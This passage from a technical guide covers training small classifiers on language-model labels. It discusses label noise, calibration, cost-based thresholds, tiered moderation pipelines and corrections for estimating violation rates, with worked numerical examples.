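| 10%, at random | 86.7% | −4.6 points |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | −12.3 points |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | −24.3 points |
| 20%, to the most easily confused label | 79.4% | −7.2 points |

Random errors in 10% of the labels had no detectable effect, and errors in 40% lowered accuracy by less than nine points. The classifier's confidence fell faster than its accuracy. This would be expected if the wrong labels compressed its scores, but the researchers also calibrated it on data with wrong labels, which may also have lowered its confidence.

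In the last row, all the wrong labels within a category were the same, so every mislabeled login question was labeled as a password question. These errors hurt performance more than twice as much as the same number of random ones, because they reinforce one another. Each row with changed labels comes from a single training run, and no person checked any of the labels.

A much simpler classifier, which only counts words and short strings of characters, reached 85.9% on all the unchanged labels. It lost 6.9 points when 20% of the labels were wrong at random, while Laya lost 3.4.

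### Errors that depend on the content

The classifier's ranking can be wrong when the language model makes more mistakes on some kinds of content than others. Suppose a model that labels threats often misreads negation. It flags 90% of harmless posts such as "I would never hurt you", but only 60% of real threats in vague language. A classifier that can distinguish these two kinds of post learns to score the harmless ones at 0.9 and the vague threats at 0.6, so any cut-off low enough to flag the threats also flags the harmless posts. More silver labels would not fix this, because they would only bring the classifier's scores closer to 0.9 and 0.6.

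Experts found errors of this kind in the silver labels of *Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models*. Llama 65B had labelled a sentence about a patient's neck as a sign of physiological change, although the sentence said that the lymph nodes were not swollen. It also made unsupported inferences from some notes. For example, it labelled a mention that a patient's husband was a paediatric neurologist as a sign that other people were concerned about the patient.

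Some labelling errors that depend on an item's content do little harm. Menon and colleagues prove that if the labeller is right more than half the time on every kind of item, and its error rate on each kind doesn't depend on the true class, the best decisions at a cut-off of 0.5 stay the same. This guarantee doesn't extend to the lower cut-off that a platform might use to find rare violations. Suppose a type of post has a 5% chance of being a violation and the labeller gets 20% of such posts wrong. The learned score is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23, so a cut-off of 0.1 would flag these posts even though their true probability is below it.

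Menon and colleagues also show that the ranking can stay the same even if errors are most common on borderline items. In one test, they flipped about 30% of the labels on images of the handwritten digits 6 and 7, mostly where the two were hard to tell apart. Two training methods still reached 94% and 96% accuracy on correctly labelled images.

Language models' errors have more structure than random label flips. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares several sources of labels for training BERT to sort sentences by nine kinds of relationship between two things, such as cause and effect.

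| Source of training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, half flipped at random | 50% | 65% |
| Correct labels, half flipped to a similar class | 50% | 41% |
| Llama-3-70b, without worked examples | 48% | 52% |
| Rules written by experts | 83% | 84% |

With random flips, each of the eight wrong classes gets only about 6% of the labels for a given kind of sentence, while the right class keeps 50%. BERT can therefore learn the right class and become more accurate than its training labels. When all the errors go to one similar class, that class also gets 50%, so the right class is no longer the most common label. Llama's labels fell between these two cases, and BERT was only about four points more accurate than they were.

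The gain varied with the labelling model. BERT was almost eight points more accurate than Llama-3.1-70b but slightly less accurate than the larger Llama-3.1-405b. On a question classification task, BERT scored more than six points lower than Llama-3-70b, which saw worked examples. A small classifier can beat the model that labelled its training data, but a team can't rely on this. The Llama models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors on the same tasks.

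### Gold-trained and silver-trained classifiers compared

For a direct comparison, Pangakis and Wolken repeated 14 classification tasks from published social science studies. The original human labels were in password-protected archives, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen them in training. The table gives median results across the tasks.

| Labeller | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on 250 human labels | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
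| BERT trained on 1,000 human labels | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| BERT trained on 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 itself | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

A team with 250 human labels would do far better here using them to improve a prompt than to train BERT directly. Pangakis and Wolken's conclusion that silver-trained and gold-trained classifiers perform comparably is fair for BERT's F1, but the gap was larger for two related models, DistilBERT (0.10) and RoBERTa (0.13).

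Models with similar F1 scores made different errors, as in Pinterest's comparison of labellers. GPT-4 found more positive cases than the classifiers trained on human labels but raised more false alarms, and BERT learned the same pattern from GPT-4's labels.

In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained RoBERTa on gold labels and on labels from two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The datasets covered film reviews, product descriptions, political manifestos and offensive tweets. The researchers trained each classifier five times and counted the test items that got the same label every time.

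| Dataset | Accuracy: gold | Accuracy: 3B | Accuracy: 7B | Unchanged: gold | Unchanged: 3B | Unchanged: 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94% | 93% | 93% | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Products | 96% | 66% | 93% | 95% | 70% | 69% |
| Manifestos | 84% | 66% | 72% | 82% | 50% | 30% |
| Tweets | 91% | 87% | 84% | 89% | 47% | 77% |

Silver labels worked almost as well as gold on film reviews, the easiest task. On product descriptions, classifiers trained on the larger Qwen model's labels were 93% accurate, but nearly a third of the items changed category between training runs. On manifestos, seven in ten items changed category. The decision on a person's post or application could therefore depend on a random number in the training software.

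Some instability is normal. Even with gold labels, 18% of the manifesto items changed. In Khan and Misri's experiment, pairs of classifiers trained on the same unchanged labels disagreed on 9.5% of test items on average, although their overall accuracy was almost identical. Lu and Smith suggest that systematic errors in silver labels amplify this variation. Squeezed scores may contribute too, because more items fall close to the cut-off, where a small difference between runs can change the label. Averaging the scores of several classifiers can make results steadier, but it doesn't remove errors that the classifiers all learned from the same labels.

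Accuracy also stopped improving earlier with silver labels as the training set grew. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the classifier's expected error into two parts:

error ≈ *D*(*P*‖*P*ₛ) + average *D*(*P*ₛ‖*P̂*),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *P* stands for the true label probabilities, *P*ₛ for the language model's and *P̂* for the classifier's. More silver labels reduce the second part, which is how imperfectly the classifier imitates the language model. They do nothing about the first part, which is how far the language model is from the truth.

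Silver labels reduced performance most on rare classes, which are often the ones a team most wants to find. On manifestos, the average F1 across classes fell from 0.79 with gold labels to 0.61 with the 7B model's labels and 0.42 with the 3B model's.

In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) sorted patients' online messages into four levels, from self-care to emergency. They trained BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, on 700 messages labelled by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested it on 300 messages with gold labels. BioBERT recognised only 7 of the 26 emergencies. Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled the messages directly using 12 worked examples, recognised 17.

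The silver labels were probably part of the problem. On the 300 gold messages, the two researchers who set the final labels changed 38% of Sonnet's, and the kappa between the two sets was only 0.35. But the training set also contained just 91 messages labelled as emergencies. When the researchers trained a simple word-based classifier on 91 messages from each level, it also recognised 17 emergencies, though its average F1 was lower than BioBERT's. Zhou and Li didn't train a classifier on gold labels, so they can't separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of having so few emergencies. Their gold labels also came from researchers, not clinicians.

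### Separate scores for the two steps

A classifier can fail because the silver labels are wrong or because it imitates them poorly, so a team should measure both. Dunivin did this when separating papers that used a language model from those that only mentioned one. DeepSeek's labels had an F1 of 0.94 against human labels. The small classifier, SciBERT (a version of BERT for scientific text), had an F1 of 0.93 against DeepSeek's labels on passages held out from training.

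Two precautions make the second score more credible. Dunivin kept each paper's passages together, so SciBERT was never tested on a paper it had trained on. The software also replaced the name of the language model in question with a placeholder. Otherwise, SciBERT could have learned that authors usually use certain popular models and ignored what the passage said.

DeepSeek matched the human labels on 91.6% of passages and SciBERT matched DeepSeek on 89%, but neither score shows how often SciBERT is right. If both figures held for the same passages, SciBERT's accuracy on a yes-or-no question could be anywhere from 80.6% to 97.4%. It would be 80.6% if SciBERT disagreed with DeepSeek only where DeepSeek was right, and 97.4% if it disagreed everywhere DeepSeek was wrong. The second case is higher because rejecting a wrong yes-or-no label gives the right answer. A team can measure the small classifier's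 accuracy directly by also running it on the gold items.

Both steps can score well even when the definition has a gap. A later check showed that many papers had used a model such as ChatGPT only to polish the text or for similar chores. The classifier counted this as use, but Dunivin wanted to count only models that served as research tools or objects of study. Statements about such chores had been uncommon in the hand-labelled passages. Dunivin trained another classifier to find and exclude them, which removed about 11,000 of 178,531 papers from the results.

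### From popular items to the remainder

A platform that has silver labels for its popular items may want to train a classifier on them and use it to label the rest. The classifier would then have to classify content that differs from its training data.

A difference in prevalence alone is easy to correct. Suppose violations on the invented platform look the same in both tiers but make up 0.5% of items in the high-traffic tier and 2% of the remainder. The odds that an item is a violation are then about four times as high in the remainder as for an identical item in the high-traffic tier. This factor is the same for every item, so the ranking within the remainder doesn't change. A post with a 20% chance of being a violation in the high-traffic tier (odds of 1 to 4) would have about a 50% chance in the remainder (odds of about 1 to 1).

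The popular items are still a poor training set. The hypothetical language model flags 244 of them, but only 45 are real violations. If the 199 false alarms have something in common, such as quoting an abusive post to criticise it, the classifier may mainly learn to recognise that. With the same error rates, 10,000 random items from the remainder would produce 376 flags, of which 180 would be real violations. The language model would cost the same to run, and the classifier would have four times as many real violations to learn from.

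Content can also differ in ways that adjusting for prevalence will not fix. In *RED-CT*, Farr, Manzonelli and colleagues (2024) note that small classifiers do poorly on data unlike their training data. Earlier research on detecting whether a writer supports or opposes something found that this held even when the training data combined several datasets. Good results on familiar data are therefore weak evidence about the remainder. Khan and Misri's test messages, for example, all came from the same generator as their training messages.

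A team can test the transfer by training one classifier on silver labels for popular items and another on the same number of silver labels for the remaining items, then comparing the two on gold labels for the remaining items. A random sample of 1,000 of these items would contain only about 20 violations, so the difference between 90% and 80% recall would be just two violations. Sampling more of the risky items and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as Pinterest does when it measures prevalence, would make the comparison more precise.

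### Ways to mix gold and silver labels

Most teams can train on some of their gold labels, as long as they keep others for testing. If a team pools 1,000 gold labels with 99,000 silver ones without weighting them, the gold labels contribute only 1% of the total penalty in training. Multiplying the penalty on each gold item by 99 would give both sources equal influence. The right weight depends on how reliable the silver labels are, and a team can choose it by testing several values on gold items held out for that purpose. If half the gold items are violations, as in a set built for testing, a heavy weight will make the classifier greatly overestimate how common violations are.

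Another option is to train on silver labels first and then on gold labels, which can correct some of what the classifier has learned. *Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models* used this order for sorting sentences from patient records into nine categories related to Alzheimer's disease. The final labels came from a vote among three BERT-type models. The table gives F1 for five of the categories and accuracy for all nine together.

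| Category | Gold only | Silver, then gold | Bronze, then gold | Silver and bronze, then gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coping strategies | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Concern from others | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Need for assistance | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Physiological changes | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Diagnostic tests | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| All nine (accuracy) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

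The extra data helped most with coping strategies and concern from others, which had the fewest gold examples. Silver labels on their own added little overall and slightly lowered the need-for-assistance score. For physiological changes, the silver set had more than four times as many sentences as the gold set but made no difference.

Experts checked 100 sentences from each set and found that about 55% of the silver labels were right, compared with 85% of the bronze ones, where GPT-4 had written the sentences to fit the categories. The silver sentences also came from intensive-care records, while the gold ones came from the long-term records of patients with Alzheimer's disease. The wrong labels or the different setting could explain why the silver data helped so little.

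A third approach is to have people replace the silver labels most likely to be wrong. Farr and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the gap between the log probabilities of its two most likely labels. Within each class, they substituted human labels for the 10% of silver labels with the lowest confidence, and used soft labels for the rest. They chose items class by class because in some cases the language model was consistently wrong about one class, and choosing from the whole dataset had made the results worse. The table gives F1 scores for labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo and for a large version of RoBERTa trained in three ways.

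| Task | GPT-3.5 itself | Silver only | 10% human, chosen at random | 10% human, low confidence, with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Misinformation | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Ideology | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Humour | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Even a random 10% of human labels helped on every task, and the full method did better still. With labels from both GPT-3.5 and the weaker Mistral-7B, it beat the language model in six of eight tests. The last column combines two changes, choosing uncertain items and using soft labels, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

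Lu and Smith had less success with a similar idea. They ranked the 7B model's labels by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, and replaced the most uncertain ones with gold labels. Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the categories. On manifestos, the share of unchanged predictions rose from 30% to 53%, but accuracy stayed at about 71%. On tweets, the share fell from 77% to 56% and accuracy dropped by two points. A model that misreads a rule or a negation may assign high probability to a wrong label, and this method leaves such errors in place.

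Their other remedy worked much better. They labelled each item several times with different worked examples in the prompt, and used human labels wherever the model's answer changed. On manifestos, accuracy and the share of unchanged predictions both rose to 82%, close to the results with gold labels alone. On tweets, accuracy reached 89%, but the share of unchanged predictions stayed at 77%. This remedy requires several model runs per item, and the amount of human work depends on how often the answers change. It also doesn't catch errors that the model makes with every set of examples.

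Human labels may therefore help more where the silver labels conflict than where the model's reported confidence is low. Krause and Chang followed the same principle by selecting similar advertisements with opposite labels, which let a few hundred expert labels outperform 100,000 from crowd workers.

Teams without gold labels to spare can try to repair silver labels automatically. Ye and colleagues' method, SiDyP, identifies training items whose assigned labels the classifier fits poorly. It takes the labels of similar items as candidates and trains a second model to choose among them. On the task with nine kinds of relationship, SiDyP raised the accuracy of BERT trained on Llama-3-70b's labels from 52% to 64%. It helped less when the original labels were better. On a task of sorting news posts into 20 topics, accuracy rose from 71% to 73%, still below the 74% that Llama achieved by labelling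 the posts itself.

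## Passing items between rules, small classifiers, language models and people

Many organisations arrange several labellers from cheapest to most expensive, usually starting with fixed rules, followed by a small classifier, a language model and finally people. Each labeller settles the items it can handle and passes the rest to the next.

The precision and recall a tier needs depend on which decisions it can make. A first tier that can only clear harmless items or pass items on needs high recall for violations, because every violation it clears stays up. Its false alarms only add work for the next tier. A tier that can remove items without further review needs high precision.

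Each tier misses some violations, and these misses add up. Suppose a small classifier forwards 95% of violations to a language model, the model flags 90% of those, and reviewers confirm 95% of the flagged ones. The pipeline then finds 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%, of all violations. Later tiers can correct a false alarm, but they never receive a violation that an earlier tier has cleared. Reviewers' decisions cover only the items that reached them, so the team has to send people a random sample of cleared items to estimate how much the early tiers miss.

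### Clearing harmless items first

In *SafeChat*, Pereira describes how the delivery company DoorDash screens more than 4 million chat messages a day. The company must decide on each message in a fraction of a second, but a language model typically takes 2 to 10 seconds. Engineers first ran a free moderation service on the chat for a couple of months and found that only a small single-digit percentage of messages were unsafe. They then trained a small classifier to recognise obviously safe messages.

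If the classifier's score for "unsafe" is above 0.5, a language model rates how threatening, profane or sexual the message is. Fewer than 10% of messages reach the language model. DoorDash censors swearing, blocks insults and, for threats, also offers to cancel the order. In the most serious cases it cancels the order itself.

Incidents involving verbal abuse fell by about half after the launch. Other changes may have contributed to the drop, but this before-and-after comparison measures harm directly, not just agreement with labels. Pereira gives no recall for the small classifier, which clears more than 3.6 million messages a day. If 0.1% of those were unsafe, DoorDash would deliver over 3,600 unsafe messages a day without running them through the language model.

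*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a similar first step at Google. The company's reviewers were checking user reports under more than 20 policies, and about 90% of the reported items were harmless. For 30 days, the researchers ran a language model in shadow mode, recording its answers without acting on them. From 2,700 items, they estimated that the model could clear 41.5% of the queue while passing 95.1% of the violations to people.

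These percentages imply that the model would have cleared about 1,120 items, including about 13 of the roughly 270 violations. The share of violations among the items left for reviewers would have risen from 10% to about 16%. Because the sample contains so few violations, the recall estimate has a margin of error of almost three percentage points.

The model had looked far more useful in an earlier test on an even mix of violating and harmless comments. At 95% recall, it cleared 85% to 99% of the harmless comments, depending on the policy. In the pilot, it would have cleared only about 46% of the harmless items. The pilot used a single prompt for all the policies, and the researchers had broadened the rules so that the model would miss fewer violations. For example, one rule could cover any comment about a person's race. Items that users report may also be harder to judge than the comments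 in the earlier test.

The researchers could change the balance of errors without rewriting the prompt. They took the probability that the model's first word would be "Yes" and moved the threshold above which an item counted as a violation. A low threshold suits a tier that clears harmless items, and a high one suits a tier that removes clear violations immediately. In the test, where half the items were violations, a threshold with 95% precision caught between 49% and nearly 100% of violations. In a queue with only 10% violations, the same error rates would give a precision of about 68%.

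### Setting a threshold from costs

A team can work out where to put a threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. As Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, explains, the best label for an item is the one with the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that the item is a violation, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_FP, and passing it has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

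(1 − *p*) × c_FP < *p* × c_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, so the team should flag even an item that is probably harmless if its chance of being harmful is above 10%.

The consequences of an error depend on the step where it happens, so one pipeline can need several thresholds. A false alarm from DoorDash's small classifier leads to one language-model call and a short delay, whereas a missed threat reaches the recipient. This difference suggests a threshold well below 0.5, unless the classifier's scores are much higher than the true probabilities.

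The formula works only if *p* is a real probability. According to *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library scikit-learn, a team can set the threshold from the costs without further tuning if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful.

### Calibrating confidence on gold labels

A language model's stated confidence doesn't meet this condition by itself. The model generates the number in the same way as the rest of its answer, and nothing makes it match how often the model is right. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) says current language models are prone to overconfidence, so substantially fewer than 90% of the predictions they make with more than 90% confidence may be correct. If a model gives each post in a group a 2% chance of being a violation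 but 15% of them are violations, a rule that clears posts below 10% will wrongly clear the whole group.

To calibrate a model, a team runs it on gold items and measures how often each kind of answer is right. Pospisil (2026), in *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering*, did this with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had labelled tweets as ironic or not. Experts had labelled the same tweets. Pospisil fitted a logistic regression,

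*p* = σ(α + β*v*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)),

and *v* is 1 if the model answered "ironic" and 0 if it didn't. The fitted probability of irony was 0.687 after a "yes" and 0.188 after a "no", which corresponds to α = −1.46 and β = 2.25. With only two possible answers, these probabilities are simply the shares of tweets in each group that the experts had labelled ironic.

Both figures are above 0.1. A team for which a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm would therefore have to flag every tweet, whatever the model answered. It would need a finer score to decide which tweets it could safely leave unflagged.

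If the model gives a probability *c* instead of a yes or no, a common method is Platt scaling. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as

*p* = σ(*a* × logit(*c*) + *b*), where logit(*c*) = log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Software chooses *a* and *b* to minimise the average penalty on the gold items, using the same −log penalty as for training a small classifier. Suppose violations make up 60% of the items that a model gives a 0.9 chance of being violations, and 30% of those it gives a 0.6 chance. Then *a* is about 0.70 and *b* about −1.13. A stated probability of 0.75 becomes 0.41, and a team that wants to flag items with a true probability above 0.1 should flag everything above a stated 0.18. The team would also need gold items with stated probabilities around 0.18, because the curve might not hold so far from the two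 points that determined it.

As long as *a* is positive, Platt scaling leaves the order of the items unchanged. A team can use it to decide where to put the threshold, but a model that scores vague threats below harmless jokes will still do so afterwards.

A calibration fitted on a gold set with a higher share of violations than production gives probabilities that are too high for production. If half the gold items are violations but only 2% of production items are, the team has to divide the odds by 49. A calibrated probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, then becomes about 0.16.

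Calibration can work with few labels when right and wrong answers are both common. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, used 100 labelled questions to calibrate a pipeline for science and medical exams. Their version of logistic regression estimates the probability that an answer is right and how uncertain that estimate is. If the probability is too low, a larger model answers the question again, and if the uncertainty is too high, a human expert takes over. In most cases the pipeline was more accurate than a single model and cost less. But on the invented platform, 100 random items from the remainder would contain only about two violations, which is too few for calibration.

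*Trust or Escalate* (2024) applies the same idea to a series of language models that judge other models' answers. The method accepts a judgement only when the judging model's confidence is high enough to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. This guarantee can be no more reliable than the human labels it is based on.

### When a review is worth its cost

People add a third option to passing or removing an item. Suppose a review costs c_R and always gives the right answer. It is the cheapest option when c_R is less than both *p* × c_FN and (1 − *p*) × c_FP, or in other words when

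c_R / c_FN < *p* < 1 − c_R / c_FP.

If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a miss as 9 and a review as 0.2, the team should send people the items whose probability of being positive is between 2.2% and 80%. It can pass items below this range and remove those above it. If a review counts as more than 0.9, no items should go to people, because acting on the model's label has a lower expected loss at every probability.

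Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second model to predict whether a language model's moderation decision was right. The second model used the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model had reported a lack of evidence or a gap in the policy. Missing evidence is a reason to ask a senior reviewer, while a gap in the policy is a reason to revise it.

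On a set of text comments, the second model sent 148 of GPT-4o-mini's roughly 900 decisions to people, while the best single measure of uncertainty sent 331. Judging from the published costs, each method caught about 100 of the 150 errors, so combining the signals more than halved the number of decisions people had to review.

Bachar and colleagues report that the combined method cut costs by 71%, but their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, by leaving the error's cost out of the total and then also subtracting it. If the benefit is counted once, the combined method costs about 44% less than the single measure, but only about 4% less than having no reviews. The saving over no reviews is so small because they set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error, so a review is worthwhile only if the model's decision has at least a 64% chance of being wrong. For errors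 that do serious harm, the ratio would be much lower and reviews would be worthwhile far more often.

On short videos, the method lowered costs for several models, but not for two of the open-weight ones. Asking a model to reason step by step raised its confidence without improving its calibration.

### Meta's rules and language model

Meta's system for governing its internal data shows how much computation a first tier of fixed rules can save. Meta needs to know what each piece of data is before it can apply privacy rules. A field called "age" might hold a person's age, which needs protection, or the number of seconds a server should keep a temporary file. Fixed rules settle about 85% of requests in a few milliseconds. A language model handles the other 15%, which are new or ambiguous, in seconds, using roughly 400 times as much computation.

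Suppose a rule decision takes 1 unit and a language-model decision takes 400. If the rules handle 85 of 100 requests and the model handles 15, the total is 85 × 1 + 15 × 400 = 6,085 units. The model accounts for 6,000 of these, or about 99%. Using it for all 100 requests would take 40,000 units, so the pipeline uses about 15% as much. Making the rules faster would save almost nothing, but cutting the model's share of requests from 15% to 10% would reduce the total by about a third.

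Meta reduces that share by turning patterns in past decisions into new rules. Software first looks for single fields that go with one category. A pattern becomes a candidate if it covers at least two pieces of data and at least 80% of them belong to the category. For cases that these rules don't cover, the software looks for combinations of fields, such as a certain team owning data of a certain type. A combination must cover at least ten examples, with at least 95% of them in the same category, and must still hold when the software repeats the search on random halves of the data.

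These requirements only select candidate rules. Two matching examples can easily be a coincidence, and even a combination that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of being right on ten examples in a row. Engineers therefore test each candidate on reviewed labels that were not used to find it, then run it in shadow mode on realistic traffic. A person has to approve any rule that could change how the company protects sensitive data. Meta also retires rules that go out of date.

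In one case, a broad new rule increased the share of requests that rules could settle, but in shadow mode it missed more data in a sensitive category. The engineers narrowed the rule before it took effect. If they had tracked only the share of requests settled, it would have looked like an improvement.

Meta sends a decision to a person when calibrated confidence is low, when three differently prompted runs of a larger model disagree, or when the item may belong to a rare category where a miss would have serious consequences. Software also removes one piece of evidence at a time and classifies the data again. If removing a single weak clue changes the label, a person checks it, even though the original label may be right.

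Another advantage of the rules over the model is that engineers can reconstruct exactly why a past decision was made. Meta doesn't publish error rates for the rules or the model, so outsiders can judge how much the pipeline saves but not how many mistakes it makes.

### Filters for AI training data and chatbots

Developers use similar pipelines to decide what language models learn from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from a training collection of more than 400 million documents. They first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers selected by experts. The 91.6% of documents that contained fewer than two of these terms stayed in the collection without further checks. This first step took almost no computation.

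In the two-tier version, a small classifier examined the rest. About 37% of its training documents had gold labels from the expert-curated collections. Another 30% were ordinary web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled, and most of the others were lectures, exams and articles that a smaller Llama model had rewritten from the expert-selected papers. Without this variety, the classifier might have learned to recognise the subject only in scientific papers. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the final model.

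In tests, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%. The low precision was acceptable because the classifier could clear harmless documents that the list had flagged. The recall figure doesn't account for dangerous ordinary web pages that the list missed, because the test included only ordinary web pages that the list had flagged. O'Brien and colleagues would have needed labels for a sample of the unflagged pages to measure how many it missed.

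The researchers set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents used in the last stage of training. A threshold of 0.5 removed only 2%. If the scores were calibrated, 0.0105 would be the right choice for someone who considered a miss 94 times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers didn't derive the threshold by weighing the two errors this way, but they did choose to remove too much rather than too little. A false alarm here removes one document out of hundreds of millions, not a person's post or account.

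Four models trained on data filtered with different combinations of the keyword list and the classifier scored between 30% and 31% on tests of the unwanted knowledge, compared with 40% without filtering. Using both filters throughout gave an average of 57.4% on general knowledge, compared with 55.5% for the keyword list alone. The classifier therefore seems to have preserved some useful material with little loss of safety, though differences this small could also come from chance in training.

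OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that read a written policy and reason about whether a text breaks it. OpenAI uses a similar internal model, Safety Reasoner, to check conversations with its chatbots. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall first select the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then examines it. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing power in some recent launches.

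The last tier doesn't always have to finish before a user gets an answer. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains that Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background, so the conversation isn't delayed and OpenAI can still step in if the model finds a problem. This is reasonable where a short exposure does little harm, but not where a single answer could be dangerous.

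A cheaper labeller can be more accurate than a more expensive one. OpenAI found that small classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. In a test with several policies at once, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model matched the gold labels on every policy for only 46% of texts, and Safety Reasoner did so for 52%. This standard is strict, since a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time if its errors were independent. A team should compare its labellers on the same gold items before it lets one overrule another.

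### The invented platform's pipeline

The invented platform's language model labels the 10,000 items in the high-traffic tier. If a small classifier labels the other 990,000 with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it finds 15,840 of the 19,800 violations among them and wrongly flags 9,702 of the 970,200 harmless items.

| | High-traffic tier | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Language model | Small classifier | |
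| Violations found | 45 | 15,840 | 15,885 |
| False alarms | 199 | 9,702 | 9,901 |
| All flagged items | 244 | 25,542 | 25,786 |
| Precision | 18% | 62% | 62% |
| Violations missed | 5 | 3,960 | 3,965 |
| Violations found, as a share of all views | 0.36% | 0.32% | 0.68% |

The language model's precision is lower because violations are rarer among popular items and its false positive rate is twice the classifier's.

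At a minute each, people can check all 244 popular items in about four hours, while checking the 25,542 flagged items in the remainder would take about 426 hours. If reviewers are always right, both jobs would remove a similar share of views of violating content, so checking a popular item would remove, on average, about 118 times as many violating views as checking a flagged item in the remainder.

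The cost formulas lead to the same division of work. An average popular item gets about 400 times as many views as an item in the remainder. Suppose the harm of an error is proportional to views, so that a false alarm costs 1 and a miss 9 in the remainder, but 400 and 3,600 in the high-traffic tier. A review costs 2 in either. In the high-traffic tier, people should check items whose probability of being a violation is between about 0.06% and 99.5%. That range includes the flagged items, 18% of which are violations, but just excludes the unflagged ones, at 0.05%. In the remainder, a review costs more than it could save, so it is cheapest to act on the classifier's flags directly.

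That would take down 9,702 harmless items. The platform could instead have the language model check the flagged items first, which would bring the model's total workload to 35,542 items, or 3.6% of the platform's items. If the model had the same error rates as before and its errors were independent of the classifier's, it would correctly confirm 14,256 violations and wrongly confirm 194 harmless items, for a precision of 99%. But the classifier learned from the language model's labels, so the two probably make many of the same mistakes. If the model confirmed half of the classifier's false alarms, precision would be 75%. In both cases, the second check would lower recall in the remainder from 80% to 72%.

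None of these checks would find the 3,960 violations that the classifier cleared. They make up 0.4% of the 964,458 items it didn't flag, so a random sample of 1,000 of those items would contain only about four. With a sample of 10,000 and correct labels, the platform would find about 41 and could estimate that the classifier had missed between roughly 2,800 and 5,200 violations. This would put its recall between about 75% and 85%.

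## Combining gold and silver labels to estimate a rate

The simplest estimate of the violation rate is the share of items that the language model flags. In the invented high-traffic tier, this silver rate is 2.44%, far above the true rate of 0.5%. The 199 false alarms add 1.99 percentage points, while the five misses subtract only 0.05.

More silver labels wouldn't fix this error. A standard 95% confidence interval around the silver rate runs from about 2.1% to 2.7%, and more labels would only narrow it around 2.44%. The model's 98% accuracy doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that a labeller with accuracy *a* can overstate or understate a rate by as much as 1 − *a*. The invented model's estimate could therefore be off by about two percentage points, and it is off by 1.94.

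### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A team that knows the model's recall *r* and false positive rate *f* can work backwards from the silver rate, just as it can from the scores of a small classifier trained on silver labels. If θ is the true rate, the measured rate *m* is *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ), and solving for θ gives

θ = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem when a disease is rare. For the invented tier, it gives (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.0044 / 0.88 = 0.5%.

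The result is sensitive to small errors in *f* because the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the team took *f* to be 1.5% instead of 2%, it would get 1.06%, more than twice the true rate. If it took *f* to be 2.5%, it would get a rate slightly below zero. Errors in recall matter much less here. Taking recall as 80% instead of 90% gives 0.56%.

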